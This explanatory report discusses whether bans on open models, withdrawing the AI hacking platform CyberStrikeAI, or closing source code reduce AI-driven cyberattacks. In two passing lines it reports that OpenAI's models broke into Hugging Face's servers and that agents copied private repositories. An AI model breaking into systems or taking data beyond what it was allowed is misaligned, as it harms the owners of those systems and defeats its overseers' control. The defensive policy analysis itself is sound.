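A ban would not erase the copies people already have or stop people in other countries from downloading the next model. It would mostly bind companies that obey American law, including Hugging Face, which is based in New York and would have had to find another model in July. It could still do some good by keeping the largest models off American cloud services, because few criminals own machines big enough to run them. But checking who rents cloud machines would achieve much of the same benefit and let a hospital use the same model for defence.

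### Withdrawing a hacking tool

The same problem arises with programs that let a model carry out attacks. CyberStrikeAI is an open-source platform that lets AI models probe a network for weaknesses. Security staff use such tools to test their own systems. The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026, then discontinued the open-source version in November because criminals were using it, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

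By then, people had made more than 1,300 copies on GitHub. ThreatBook removed its own version, but independent copies stayed online. Attackers also had substitutes. Italian and Swiss authorities had just warned about several similar tools, including Cairn, which was used in the autumn's campaign against online shops.

The withdrawal therefore fails both conditions. Defenders gained no lead, because everybody had received the program at the same time, and a criminal who lost CyberStrikeAI could switch to another tool the same day. The old copies will, however, get no more improvements from ThreatBook. The company also warned users to question the safety of copies that appear elsewhere. Those copies may contain malware, which should worry criminals, but honest testers run the same risk.

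ThreatBook could still restrict what it builds next. Releasing a new feature only to verified customers would give them a lead as long as nobody leaks it or writes an equivalent.

### Closing the source code

Ordinary software companies face a related choice about whether to publish their source code. If AI can read the code and list its flaws, publishing it may seem reckless. The scheduling company Cal.com has reportedly closed its code for this reason.

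It is reasonable to worry that publishing source code helps attackers. An attacker who has the code can search it for flaws on their own machine for weeks, and the company will see nothing until the attack. Without the code, the attacker has to probe the live service, which is slower and leaves traces in the logs. GitLab, which publishes much of its code, was among the products with critical flaws in October.

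Hiding the code is a weak defence against a capable agent. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers without seeing the source code. Anyone who downloaded an open program before it closed still has that copy, and much of the old code usually survives in the new version. Closing the source works best for new code, but only until somebody steals it. The agents in July copied four of Hugging Face's private repositories.

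A company that closes its source code also gives up outside help, which is more available than it used to be, and has to pay for its own checks. Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects for flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces grants for patching widely used projects and making them resistant to whole classes of attack.

Unlike Cal.com, curl has kept its code public, and it has also opened up its reports of minor flaws. Curl runs on other people's machines, so its users have to install each fix themselves. Cal.com can update its own website within minutes of finding a flaw, so even a short lead over attackers is useful to it.

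A company in that position could benefit from closing its code if it then used AI to search the code thoroughly and fixed the flaws it found. If it closes the code without searching it, the flaws will still be there when an agent starts probing the site.
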